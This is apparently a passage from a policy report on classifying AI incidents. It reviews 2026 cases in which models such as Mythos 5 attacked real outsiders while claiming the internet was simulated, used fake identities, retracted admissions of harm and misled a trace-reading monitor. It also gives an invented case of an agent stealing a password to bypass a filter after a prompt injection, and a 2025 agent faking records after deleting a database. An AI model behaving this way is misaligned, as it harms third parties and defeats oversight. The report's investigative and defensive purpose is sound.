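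| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to operational failures because it had told the models that they were offline. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

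Anthropic withdrew this reading on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The assessment found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had been reckless, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It still found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. The known facts about what the three models had done had barely changed since July. But in July Anthropic had largely accepted the models' own account of what they believed, and by September it had tested that account in several ways.

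### Reading the traces

The reasoning trace is the obvious place to start. Mythos 5's session ran to almost 1,900 actions. Early on, the model wrote in its trace that publishing the package in the real library would be a real attack and therefore unacceptable, and then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security firms' scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic found only three places in the trace, about 1% of all actions, where the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign that the internet was real. The model described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question in the rest.

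The trace is good evidence that the possibility of real harm had come up. It is much weaker evidence that the model dismissed that possibility honestly, because the model may have written the argument to defend a choice it had already made. Traces are more useful for finding out which mistake to test for. Opus 4.7 stated plainly in its trace that its target was a real company, so the mistake to test for was believing it had permission.

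Investigators also need the original reasoning trace. Developers often show outsiders a summary written by a second model. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the UK AI Security Institute's incident with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. The team thinks the summarising model was refusing while the agent carried on. An investigator who saw only the summary could mistake the summarising model's refusal for the agent's.

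### Questioning the model

Investigators can also cut a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and see how the model answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the model had seen far more evidence of the real internet. The figure jumped again after the software condensed the session's history for the second time. The answers therefore seem to have depended more on what the model had recently been doing than on the evidence.

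Mythos 5's answers about its own actions are unreliable evidence. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

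Leading questions also make a model's answers hard to interpret. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. It may have been able to work this out all along, or it may have been agreeing with a sceptical questioner. Investigators can learn more by changing one detail of the question and comparing the answers.

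### Showing the evidence out of context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the session separately. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, while the model had identified only 1% in the original trace. For the research model, fresh copies identified 66% and the original trace showed 31% during the period when the model was actively considering the question.

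The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore. But Mythos 5 had answered it for most of the same evidence, which it called simulated, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for its mistake.

This still doesn't show that the model was pretending. People who have been told that an alarm is a drill may also explain away smoke, at least for a while. The method can show whether a system is unable to read the evidence or only reads it badly in context, but not whether a bad reading comes from bias or deliberate pretence.

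### Replaying the incident with altered evidence

Replay experiments give the most direct evidence, because they test whether a supposed reason affects behaviour. They work like the reruns used to look for planted instructions, except that investigators start partway through the incident and can alter anything the model sees.

Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added technical signs that the connection was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. This is a serious problem for the July explanation, because if a false belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

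The belief did have some effect, however. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within scope stopped 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Cutting off a running agent's access is therefore more reliable than reminding it to stay within scope.

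Opus 4.7 responded differently. Evidence that the target was a long-established business made no difference, because the model already thought the company was real. But when Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system fell from 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read data. A direct note from the operator stopped this completely. Opus 4.7 seems to have wrongly believed it had permission, although it was reckless to attack a real company for so long without checking.

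The replays also undermined the most reassuring finding from July, that the research model had backed off. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its good conduct in the original run may have been luck. But when Anthropic added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay soon after its target went offline. The lack of an approved way to give up seems to have contributed to the incident.

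Replays usually start after the model has already done something questionable, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. In longer replays, another AI model has to invent the replies from outside systems, and these may be unconvincing. The difference in how often the behaviour occurs between two versions of a replay is therefore more trustworthy than the rate in either one.

### Looking inside the model

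Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity instead of its text. One tool that Anthropic used turns this activity into a written description. The trace explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of Mythos 5's actions. In 44 of these, the tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real.

That might mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool can produce false details, and Anthropic treats its results as inconclusive by themselves. Some descriptions also have an innocent reading. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe an answer that argued for continuing. A public authority should not base a finding on this kind of evidence yet.

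Anthropic's researchers say they trust traces and follow-up answers most because they have the most experience with them. But the replays seem to deserve more weight in deciding whether a mistake was honest, since relying on the traces misled the company in July.

### Testing whether the behaviour recurs

A single incident can be a fluke, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. These rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated some part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. The results are therefore better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually prone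 to this behaviour than of how often any of the models would do it in ordinary use.

Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. It had trained two versions of the model and released the one that staff had found more usable. That version was trained without a set of exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. This finding is useful for building the next model, but it does not help to classify the incident.

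### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, except that it had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, on July 28 its staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They reviewed 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was Mythos 5's attack on the software project, whose human maintainer rejected the malicious code.

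There was a fault in this case too. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. This might have supported calling the incident an accident if agents had not also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. An operator with records of many similar runs can check in the same way whether the behaviour also occurs without the fault. If it does, the fault is not the whole explanation. This check is much quicker than setting up a replay.

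AISI was more careful in August than Anthropic had been in July. It said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this for the institute and reported in October. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words, such as "persona" for a real person, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated replies from outside systems, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of its task. They ran each model 225 times, varying the number of clarifications.

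After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, Mythos 5 continued it in three of 25 runs.

This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the model had enough information to answer the question correctly and attacked anyway. It may have persisted partly because the edited summary still described an attack in progress and listed further steps. A prohibition in the user's own instructions might also have worked better than one in a summary. But neither possibility explains why the clarifications changed the model's answers much more than its actions.

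Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was artificial because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such files. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness would probably have also produced some for the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

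Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

### Why newer models behaved better

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. A model from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did so in 32% of runs, although it usually wrote that the replies it was getting were fabricated.

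*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why its successors did better. Anthropic credits improved training. Its September assessment compared Mythos 5 with a version that had branched off partway through training and received more exercises in respecting limits. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

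AISI's researchers think the newer models may simply be better at recognising a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the extra training improves test scores, but the comparison was also run in a simulation, so it cannot establish how the models would behave outside one. An operator should therefore not assume that installing the next version of the model will fix a misbehaving agent.

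### Access, records and time

To use these methods, investigators must be able to run the exact model involved, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. METR could not run the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so it could not do replays with that model. Investigators also need complete transcripts, including what the model read and its original reasoning. The water company could supply its agent's records, but if it used a hosted model, it would probably need the developer to run the experiments.

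The work is also slow. Anthropic's September assessment came nearly seven weeks after the company began its search, and AISI's investigation took about 12 weeks from the first alert. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent review runs for an initial eight weeks. A lead agency has to be chosen much earlier than that.

Each organisation was investigating an incident in its own tests, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's September findings are more credible because they were worse for the company than its July findings. AISI is also giving METR access to its transcripts.

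Both organisations relied on AI models for much of the analysis. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5, one of the models they were studying, to classify all the results. Anthropic could not check every classification by hand, and its first AI-assisted search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Classification errors matter less when investigators compare two versions of an experiment, because the errors are likely to affect both versions.

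More worryingly, the model under investigation may mislead the model checking it. Anthropic tested a monitor based on another Claude model on the Mythos 5 session. It flagged only about 1% of actions, because the reasoning trace claimed that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the trace, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the trace would have made the research model's incident harder to detect, since the monitor flagged it only because the model had written about the harm. It makes sense to run such a check both with and without the trace, and have a person review the places where the results differ.

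### Telling an honest mistake from misbehaviour

The most useful test is to correct the supposed mistake and see whether the behaviour stops. For the water company, the developer would replay the Sunday morning with the right pressure limits and backup address. If the agent stays within the limits in nearly every replay, the incident was probably an accident. If it exceeds them or looks for a way around them, the wrong settings do not explain what it did. Even without a replay, evidence that the agent had recognised a restriction and worked around it would also suggest that the incident was not an accident.

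By this test, the Mythos 5 incidents at Anthropic and AISI are autonomous misbehaviour, though faults in the tests made them possible or more likely. Opus 4.7 is harder to classify, because correcting its mistake about permission changed its behaviour, which suggests an accident, but it had spent a long time attacking a company it knew was real. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but another configuration error stopped it. This also suggests an accident, but Anthropic has analysed the case only briefly, so its classification should stay open.

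A misconfiguration may explain how a system gained access without explaining why it acted. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents began with different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's tests were connected by mistake, and AISI opened the connection on purpose. Models still attacked outsiders in all three cases.

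Investigators also cannot establish why a model acted from its statement that it thought everything was simulated, however sincere that sounds, or from a single run in which it stopped. The absence of a secret goal is weak evidence of an accident, since Mythos 5 was trying to complete its assigned task throughout.

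## Setting a provisional classification

The experiments that explained the incidents of summer 2026 took weeks, but somebody has to choose a lead agency within hours. Until the cause is known, that agency has to work from a provisional classification. This is a stated judgement of the incident's origin, with probabilities, a level of confidence and a time for review. At 4 a.m. a duty officer might record the water company's incident as probably an attack, then by evening change the entry to probably the agent's own doing. Both entries can be reasonable given the evidence available when each was made.

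### What the officer writes down

The officer first lists the possible origins and gives each a probability. The list should include attack, accident, autonomous misbehaviour and "something not listed", and the probabilities should add up to one. "Undetermined" describes the state of the inquiry, not a cause, so it doesn't belong in this list. It is the right label when no origin is clearly the most likely. The officer should separately estimate how likely the case is to remain undetermined at the next review, so that other agencies know how much their plans can rely on an early answer.

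*Fault Trees*, a 1978 study of how people judge what could go wrong in a complex system, found that they were quite insensitive to failures left out of a diagram. They also judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. A form that lists "foreign state", "criminal group" and "insider" but has only one line for misbehaviour would therefore probably inflate the total share given to attack. It is safer to give each origin one line and subdivide later. The share for "something not listed" will be a guess, perhaps 5%, but it should increase if the evidence looks surprising under every listed origin.

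The evidence needs its own entries, with times and sources. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, follow military warning practice in distinguishing an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened. Governments could draw up the indicators in advance. Their seven proposed indicators, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, are signs of a system escaping control. An officer with only that list would tend to classify incidents as autonomous misbehaviour, so attacks and accidents need their own lists.

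The last entry is the review time, which should be a fixed hour or the arrival of the next important finding, whichever comes first. US intelligence analysts already work in a similar way. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells them to assess alternative explanations, identify what would change their judgement and explain any change from an earlier judgement.

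### Separate confidence in who acted and why

A single confidence rating would hide the difference between knowing which system acted and knowing why it acted. The table below breaks down the 16 entries for which Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence on both questions in November 2026.

| Confidence that an autonomous agent acted | Entries | High confidence in the reason | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
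| High | 13 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| High or medium, depending on the incident | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's four incidents and the AI Security Institute's case are all rated high for the actor and medium for the reason. The matplotlib blog post is rated low for both.

The selection of cases explains part of this pattern. Lemieux and Abouzeid excluded human-directed misuse and took only incidents that became public between February and September 2026 and had an accessible primary source, such as a developer's disclosure or a victim's account. These rules favour cases in which the actor was already known. The test for rating the reason was stricter, since a high rating required a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. The size of the gap is therefore partly due to the method. Its direction is more believable,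 because the causes of even some of the year's most closely investigated incidents are rated only medium.

A 2025 case shows how easily the two judgements are confused. An AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then created more than 4,000 fake user records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the agent recognised that humans would intervene if they saw the error, and worked to prevent this. The fake records are good evidence of what the agent did but much weaker evidence of what it recognised, because an agent clumsily trying to refill a table it had emptied might have left the same records.

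The officer may need more than one confidence rating for the actor. Herbert Lin, writing on cyberattacks, distinguishes several kinds of attribution, the last being attribution to the party ultimately responsible, and notes that each involves some factual uncertainty. The officer should therefore rate confidence in the agent's role separately from confidence in any outsider's instructions.

### An invented example

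The following numbers for the water company are invented to show the method, and nobody should reuse them in a real incident. They leave out "something not listed" to keep the arithmetic short.

At the start, the officer knows only that pressure settings have changed and data has gone to an unknown address. That looks like an intrusion, so the officer sets starting probabilities, called priors, of 0.60 for attack, 0.25 for accident and 0.15 for autonomous misbehaviour. For each new finding, the officer then estimates a likelihood, which is how probable the finding would be if the incident had a given origin.

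The first finding is that the activity came from the company's own agent sessions. Many intruders would have used a stolen password or their own tools, so the likelihood of this finding is only 0.2 for an attack, against 0.7 for an accident and 0.8 for misbehaviour. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.12, 0.175 and 0.12. Dividing each by their total, 0.415, gives new probabilities of 0.29 for an attack, 0.42 for an accident and 0.29 for misbehaviour, so accident is now the leading explanation.

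Next, the logs show that the agent met several blocks and found a way around each one. A wrong setting would rarely produce this, so accident gets a likelihood of 0.1 and the other two get 0.8 each. The result is 0.46 for attack, 0.08 for accident and 0.46 for misbehaviour. Attack and misbehaviour have both become much more probable because accident has become less so, but the finding doesn't help distinguish between them.

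Finally, a complete search of the prompts, documents and memory finds no planted instruction. The likelihood of this result is 0.95 for both accident and misbehaviour, and 0.15 for attack, to allow for tampering somewhere the search could not reach, such as the training data. The probabilities become 0.12, 0.14 and 0.75, which sum to 1.01 because of rounding.

The result is only as reliable as the likelihoods, which depend on the quality of the tests for instructions and motives. If the search had had an even chance of missing a planted instruction, the probability of attack would have stayed at 0.31 and that of misbehaviour would have reached only 0.59. The officer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, so two alerts from one firewall about one transfer are a single finding. Once the activity is known to come from the agent's sessions, "attack" mostly means that someone hijacked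 the agent, so the officer must estimate the later likelihoods for that kind of attack.

UK government guidance for forensic scientists also weighs findings between mutually exclusive propositions. AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha, in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, propose a phased version of this approach for digital evidence. The three-way split between attack, accident and autonomous misbehaviour can mislead when an incident has two of these origins at once, because the propositions are then no longer mutually exclusive.

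### From probabilities to a choice of lead

To decide who should lead, the officer needs to estimate how much harm each choice would do under each origin, as well as how probable each origin is, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In the invented scale below, 0 means no avoidable harm and 10 means the worst result.

| Choice | If attack | If accident | If misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
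| Security lead | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Civilian lead | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Parallel tracks | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The penalty of 10 applies when a civilian body restores the service while an intruder still has access. Parallel tracks always carry a penalty of 2 because they duplicate work and slow decisions. The institutional arguments for and against parallel tracks are a separate matter.

The officer calculates the expected loss of a choice by multiplying the loss for each origin by that origin's probability and adding the results. With the opening probabilities, choosing a security lead has an expected loss of 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 5, or 2.25. The next table gives the figures at each stage, calculated from unrounded probabilities.

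| Stage | Attack | Accident | Misbehaviour | Loss: security lead | Loss: civilian lead | Loss: parallel tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening estimate | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.25 | 6.45 | 2.00 |
| Activity came from the agent's sessions | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 3.98 | 3.76 | 2.00 |
| Agent worked around blocks | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 2.79 | 5.96 | 2.00 |
| No planted instruction found | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 4.55 | 3.42 | 2.00 |

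Parallel tracks have the lowest expected loss throughout, although the leading explanation changes from attack to accident to a tie and then to misbehaviour.

A single security lead becomes the better choice when its expected loss falls below 2. This happens when the probability of an attack exceeds 0.60 if misbehaviour is the only alternative, or 0.67 if accident is. If the remaining probability is split between the two as in the opening estimate, the threshold is about 0.64, which is very close to where the officer started.

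A civilian lead can't be the best choice if the probability of attack is 0.20 or more, whatever the other probabilities. At the final stage, with attack at 0.12, the probability of accident would have to exceed about 0.61 for a civilian lead to be best. If investigators had ruled out attack entirely, it would need to be only slightly above one third. Even certainty about misbehaviour would not favour a single lead, because the loss would be 5 under the security body and 3 under the civilian body. These losses assume that neither body is well suited to handling misbehaving systems, and a body designed for that job would need its own row.

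These results depend quite a lot on the cost of parallel tracks. Parallel tracks are the best choice at every stage only if they cost less than 2.25, so an officer slightly more pessimistic about that cost would have begun with a security lead. At a cost of 3, a security lead is better at the start and after the second finding, while parallel tracks are better at the other two stages. At a cost of 4, parallel tracks are never the best choice, and the best lead alternates between security and civilian at each stage, starting with security. Changing the lead would add costs that the table omits.

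By contrast, halving the loss from a civilian lead during an attack, from 10 to 5, leaves parallel tracks ahead at all four stages. In this example, officials would do better to find out from exercises how much time two bodies lose by working side by side than to argue over that loss, though they might well argue hardest about it because it describes the worst outcome.

### Where the priors could come from

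An officer can't get the opening probabilities from public records of AI incidents, because those records don't show what share of alarms like this one turn out to be attacks, accidents or misbehaviour. The sample that Lemieux and Abouzeid used leaves out human-directed attacks, so it can't give that share. They also list several signs that the public record is an undercount. For example, monitoring covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of OpenAI's disclosed cases.

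Only one of their sources, the AI Security Institute's report, gives the total number of runs, including those without trouble. About 8% of them included unsanctioned actions, but they came from a hacking exercise with reduced safeguards, which is very different from scheduling pumps. An officer would also need comparable rates for attacks and faults to turn that rate into a prior for an alarm.

An operator's own past alerts are probably the best starting point, if it recorded what each one turned out to be. The officer can then adjust the estimates for the circumstances. The starting probability of misbehaviour should be higher for an agent in a hacking test with its safeguards off than for one that has scheduled pumps without trouble for a year, and a newly published flaw in the company's software should raise the probability of an attack. Two or three people should write down their estimates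 before comparing them, since the first number said aloud tends to influence the others.

The officer can also check whether the prior makes any difference. With equal priors of one third, the same three findings give 0.03 for attack, 0.10 for accident and 0.87 for misbehaviour. If the officer keeps the original ratio of accident to misbehaviour, attack would need a prior above about 0.92 to remain more likely than not after all three findings. A disagreement over whether the prior for attack should be 0.50 or 0.70 would therefore matter for the first choice of lead, but much less for the last.

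Investigators could report only the strength of the evidence and leave the prior to someone else. Together, the three findings are about 25 times as probable under misbehaviour as under attack, a figure forensic scientists call a likelihood ratio. An officer who first thought attack four times as likely as misbehaviour should now think misbehaviour about six times as likely as attack. The calculation is simple, but Lund and Iyer (2022) point out in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that few texts explain how the recipient of such a ratio should use it. In an AI incident, the recipients could be a police force that mostly sees attacks and a regulator that mostly sees faults. If each states its prior, they can tell whether they disagree about the evidence or only about their priors.

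### Putting uncertainty into words

Most people who receive a classification will read a sentence, not a table. The US standard ties words to seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), guidance from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), has a similar scale. It explicitly covers events that have already happened, so it suits a judgement about origin.

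The US and UK scales don't match. After the first finding in the example, accident was the leading explanation at 42%, which is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. In an incident that crosses borders, the officer should therefore give a rough number as well as the word. PHIA prefers words because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the judgement behind it, which is a fair concern, but here the number is needed to prevent misunderstanding.

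Confidence is separate from probability. PHIA rates it high, moderate or low according to the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Two officers might both put misbehaviour at 75%, one from a single log and the other from several independent records. The expected losses would be the same, but the first officer's estimate could change much more when new evidence arrives. Low confidence is therefore a reason to review early and to prefer choices that are easy to reverse.

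ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, argued that this rule had not ended the confusion. Agencies defined the confidence levels differently, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also gives an example of a pairing that makes no sense, a low-confidence judgement that an invasion is almost certain. An officer can avoid both problems by naming the missing evidence behind the confidence rating, such as a memory store that nobody has searched.

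Some cyber analysts already use these conventions, so an operator's security contractor may know them. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts the US levels, particularly for attribution. Its definition of high confidence includes having found little potential for deception. That is hard to establish when an agent may have been able to edit its own logs, and a responder with no other copy shouldn't claim to have done so. By contrast, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that the states it studied rarely gave levels of confidence or likelihood when they publicly blamed someone for a cyber operation.

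For the water company, the officer might write the following entry after the third finding. It reserves 5% for "something not listed" and scales down the other figures to make room.

- Provisional classification, Sunday 6 p.m.: autonomous misbehaviour, likely (about 71%). Accident about 13%, attack about 11%, something not listed about 5%.
- Who acted: high confidence that the company's agent issued the commands, from session logs and the cloud provider's separate records. Moderate confidence that no outsider instructed it, because nobody has checked the training data.
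- Why: low confidence. The developer has not yet replayed the incident.
- Evidence against: the outside storage address is still unexplained.
- Chance that the origin will still be undetermined at the next review: about 60%.
- Next review: Monday 9 a.m., or at once if anyone identifies the owner of the storage address.

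## Incidents with more than one origin

The water company's Sunday evening entry divides the probabilities among attack, accident and autonomous misbehaviour as if only one of them could be true. But if the unexplained storage address belongs to an outsider who exploited an agent already breaking its limits, the incident was both misbehaviour and an attack, and an engineer's mistake may have made both possible.

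Hoffmann notes that several causes of harm can be active at once, and that people often attack an AI system in order to misuse it. She also describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. When a borderline case lacks evidence, she assumes that nobody intended the harm. This assumption is reasonable when sorting past incidents for research, but it would be dangerous for a responder who may still have an intruder in the system.

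### A mistake opens the way

Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident began with a misconfigured connection and became misbehaviour when the model used it to attack real systems. Closing the connection removes that route but does not change the model.

Incidents in which an agent exploits an operator's mistake may be common. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also give the exploitation of a human error as an example of what a control incident could involve, so an operator's mistake does not rule out a control incident.

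### A small planted request, a large response

There seems to be no well-documented public case in which an adversary instructed an agent that was already disposed to go much further than told, so this example is invented. On Saturday, an outsider hides an instruction in a supplier's document for a water company's AI agent to email a list of the company's pump models. On Sunday, a filter blocks the email. The agent finds a maintenance password on a server, uses it to bypass the filter, and sends the list with network diagrams and customer records. Logging in with that password also puts two pumping stations into a test mode, which raises their pressure.

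The outsider asked for a list of little value, and the agent did the rest unasked. The agent would have spent the night scheduling pumps as usual if it had not read the planted text, but the filter would have stopped the attack had the agent not persisted. If the police catch the outsider, the company still has an agent that steals passwords when blocked, and replacing only the agent would not stop the outsider from trying again.

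### An outsider takes advantage

An adversary can also step in after something has gone wrong. The July intrusion at Hugging Face made this possible, though there is no public sign that it happened. A criminal who found the agents' outside storage account could have used the stolen credentials in it, and an outsider able to post on the agents' message board might have given them new targets.

If somebody began instructing an agent that had been misbehaving on its own, the incident would become an attack, with little change in the victim's logs. Investigators who find on the first day that nobody instructed the agent therefore need to keep checking whether somebody has since started.

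CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert dated November 30, 2026, describes hacking tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The agency had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The tools let attackers try more targets and more routes, so attackers will probably find an accidentally exposed system sooner.

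### Stuxnet, an attack that looked like bad machinery

An attacker can also make deliberate damage look like a malfunction. Stuxnet, which did not involve AI, was malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that Stuxnet's makers wanted to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operators.

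Different versions of the software attacked the centrifuges in different ways. The older version closed valves so that gas pressure would build up inside them. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes how it first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control-room screens and automatic alarms showed normal operation. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that for almost seven minutes near the end of the attack, this version also blocked any attempt to change the equipment's settings.

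The newer version changed the rotors' speed. It commanded them to spin about a third faster for 15 minutes. About a month later, it spent 50 minutes slowing them towards a stop and bringing them back up to speed. Langner found that this version did not use the recorded readings, although popular accounts often say that they hid this attack too. It suspended the normal control program, so any screen showing rotor speed would have stayed at the last normal value.

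The operators have not said publicly what they believed, but they had good reason to blame the machines. The centrifuges were an old and fragile design. Broken ones appeared as grey dots on the control screens, and were so ordinary that Iran let them be seen in official press photographs in 2008. Officials close to the international inspectors put normal failures at up to 10% a year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Within a few months in late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 8,700 centrifuges, which is about a year's worth of failures at that rate.

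Albright and colleagues seriously considered poor manufacture or assembly as an explanation. They thought it odd that the plant's second group of machines would be worse made than its first, and that the faults would take so long to appear. But they could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor controller that the newer version of Stuxnet targeted. Langner also accepts that the 2009 problems could have had another cause. The code is therefore strong evidence of what the attackers intended, but much weaker evidence of what broke the centrifuges.

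It is also unclear how long the operators were mistaken. The newer version dates from June 2009. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010, and in November of that year Iran's president acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems in some centrifuges. If the operators blamed the machines throughout, they were wrong for up to 17 months. But somebody had submitted the older version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, when no antivirus company understood it. If that version was already running at Natanz, the operators may have been wrong for about three years. The head of Iran's atomic agency claimed his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm, but Albright and colleagues thought the inspectors' figures implied much more serious damage if Stuxnet had struck the plant.

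Langner argues that the Stuxnet attackers deliberately avoided wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once, because Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Frequent breakdowns helped hide the sabotage. Using an operator's past alerts to set the starting probabilities for a new incident therefore has a weakness, because an attacker can imitate a fault if most earlier alerts were faults.

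A responder also can't rely on a system's own readings to clear it. Langner thinks the plant's staff could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. At the water company, someone should read the pressure from a gauge that does not report through the agent or the pump controllers.

### The "primary cause" footnote

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control incident by an agent's uninstructed actions. Under a footnote, actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model (one given a hidden trigger) count as instructed, so they are "not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident.

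This makes sense when an agent only follows the planted instructions, because the responders' main task is then to find and shut out the adversary. It works less well for the agent that was asked for a list of pumps and stole a password. Under the main definition, the theft is uninstructed because nobody directed the agent to steal a password. But the footnote covers actions "resulting from" an injection, and on a broad reading that includes the theft. Without the injection, the agent would have had nothing to send.

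It is better to read the footnote as applying to each action separately. The attempt to email the list was instructed, while the password theft and the copying of customer records were not. Under the footnote, the instructed actions are not the primary cause of a control incident, but a control incident can still occur alongside an attack. Under the broad reading, a trivial planted request would excuse everything the agent did next, although an operator's own misconfiguration would not. The footnote was probably not meant to have that effect.

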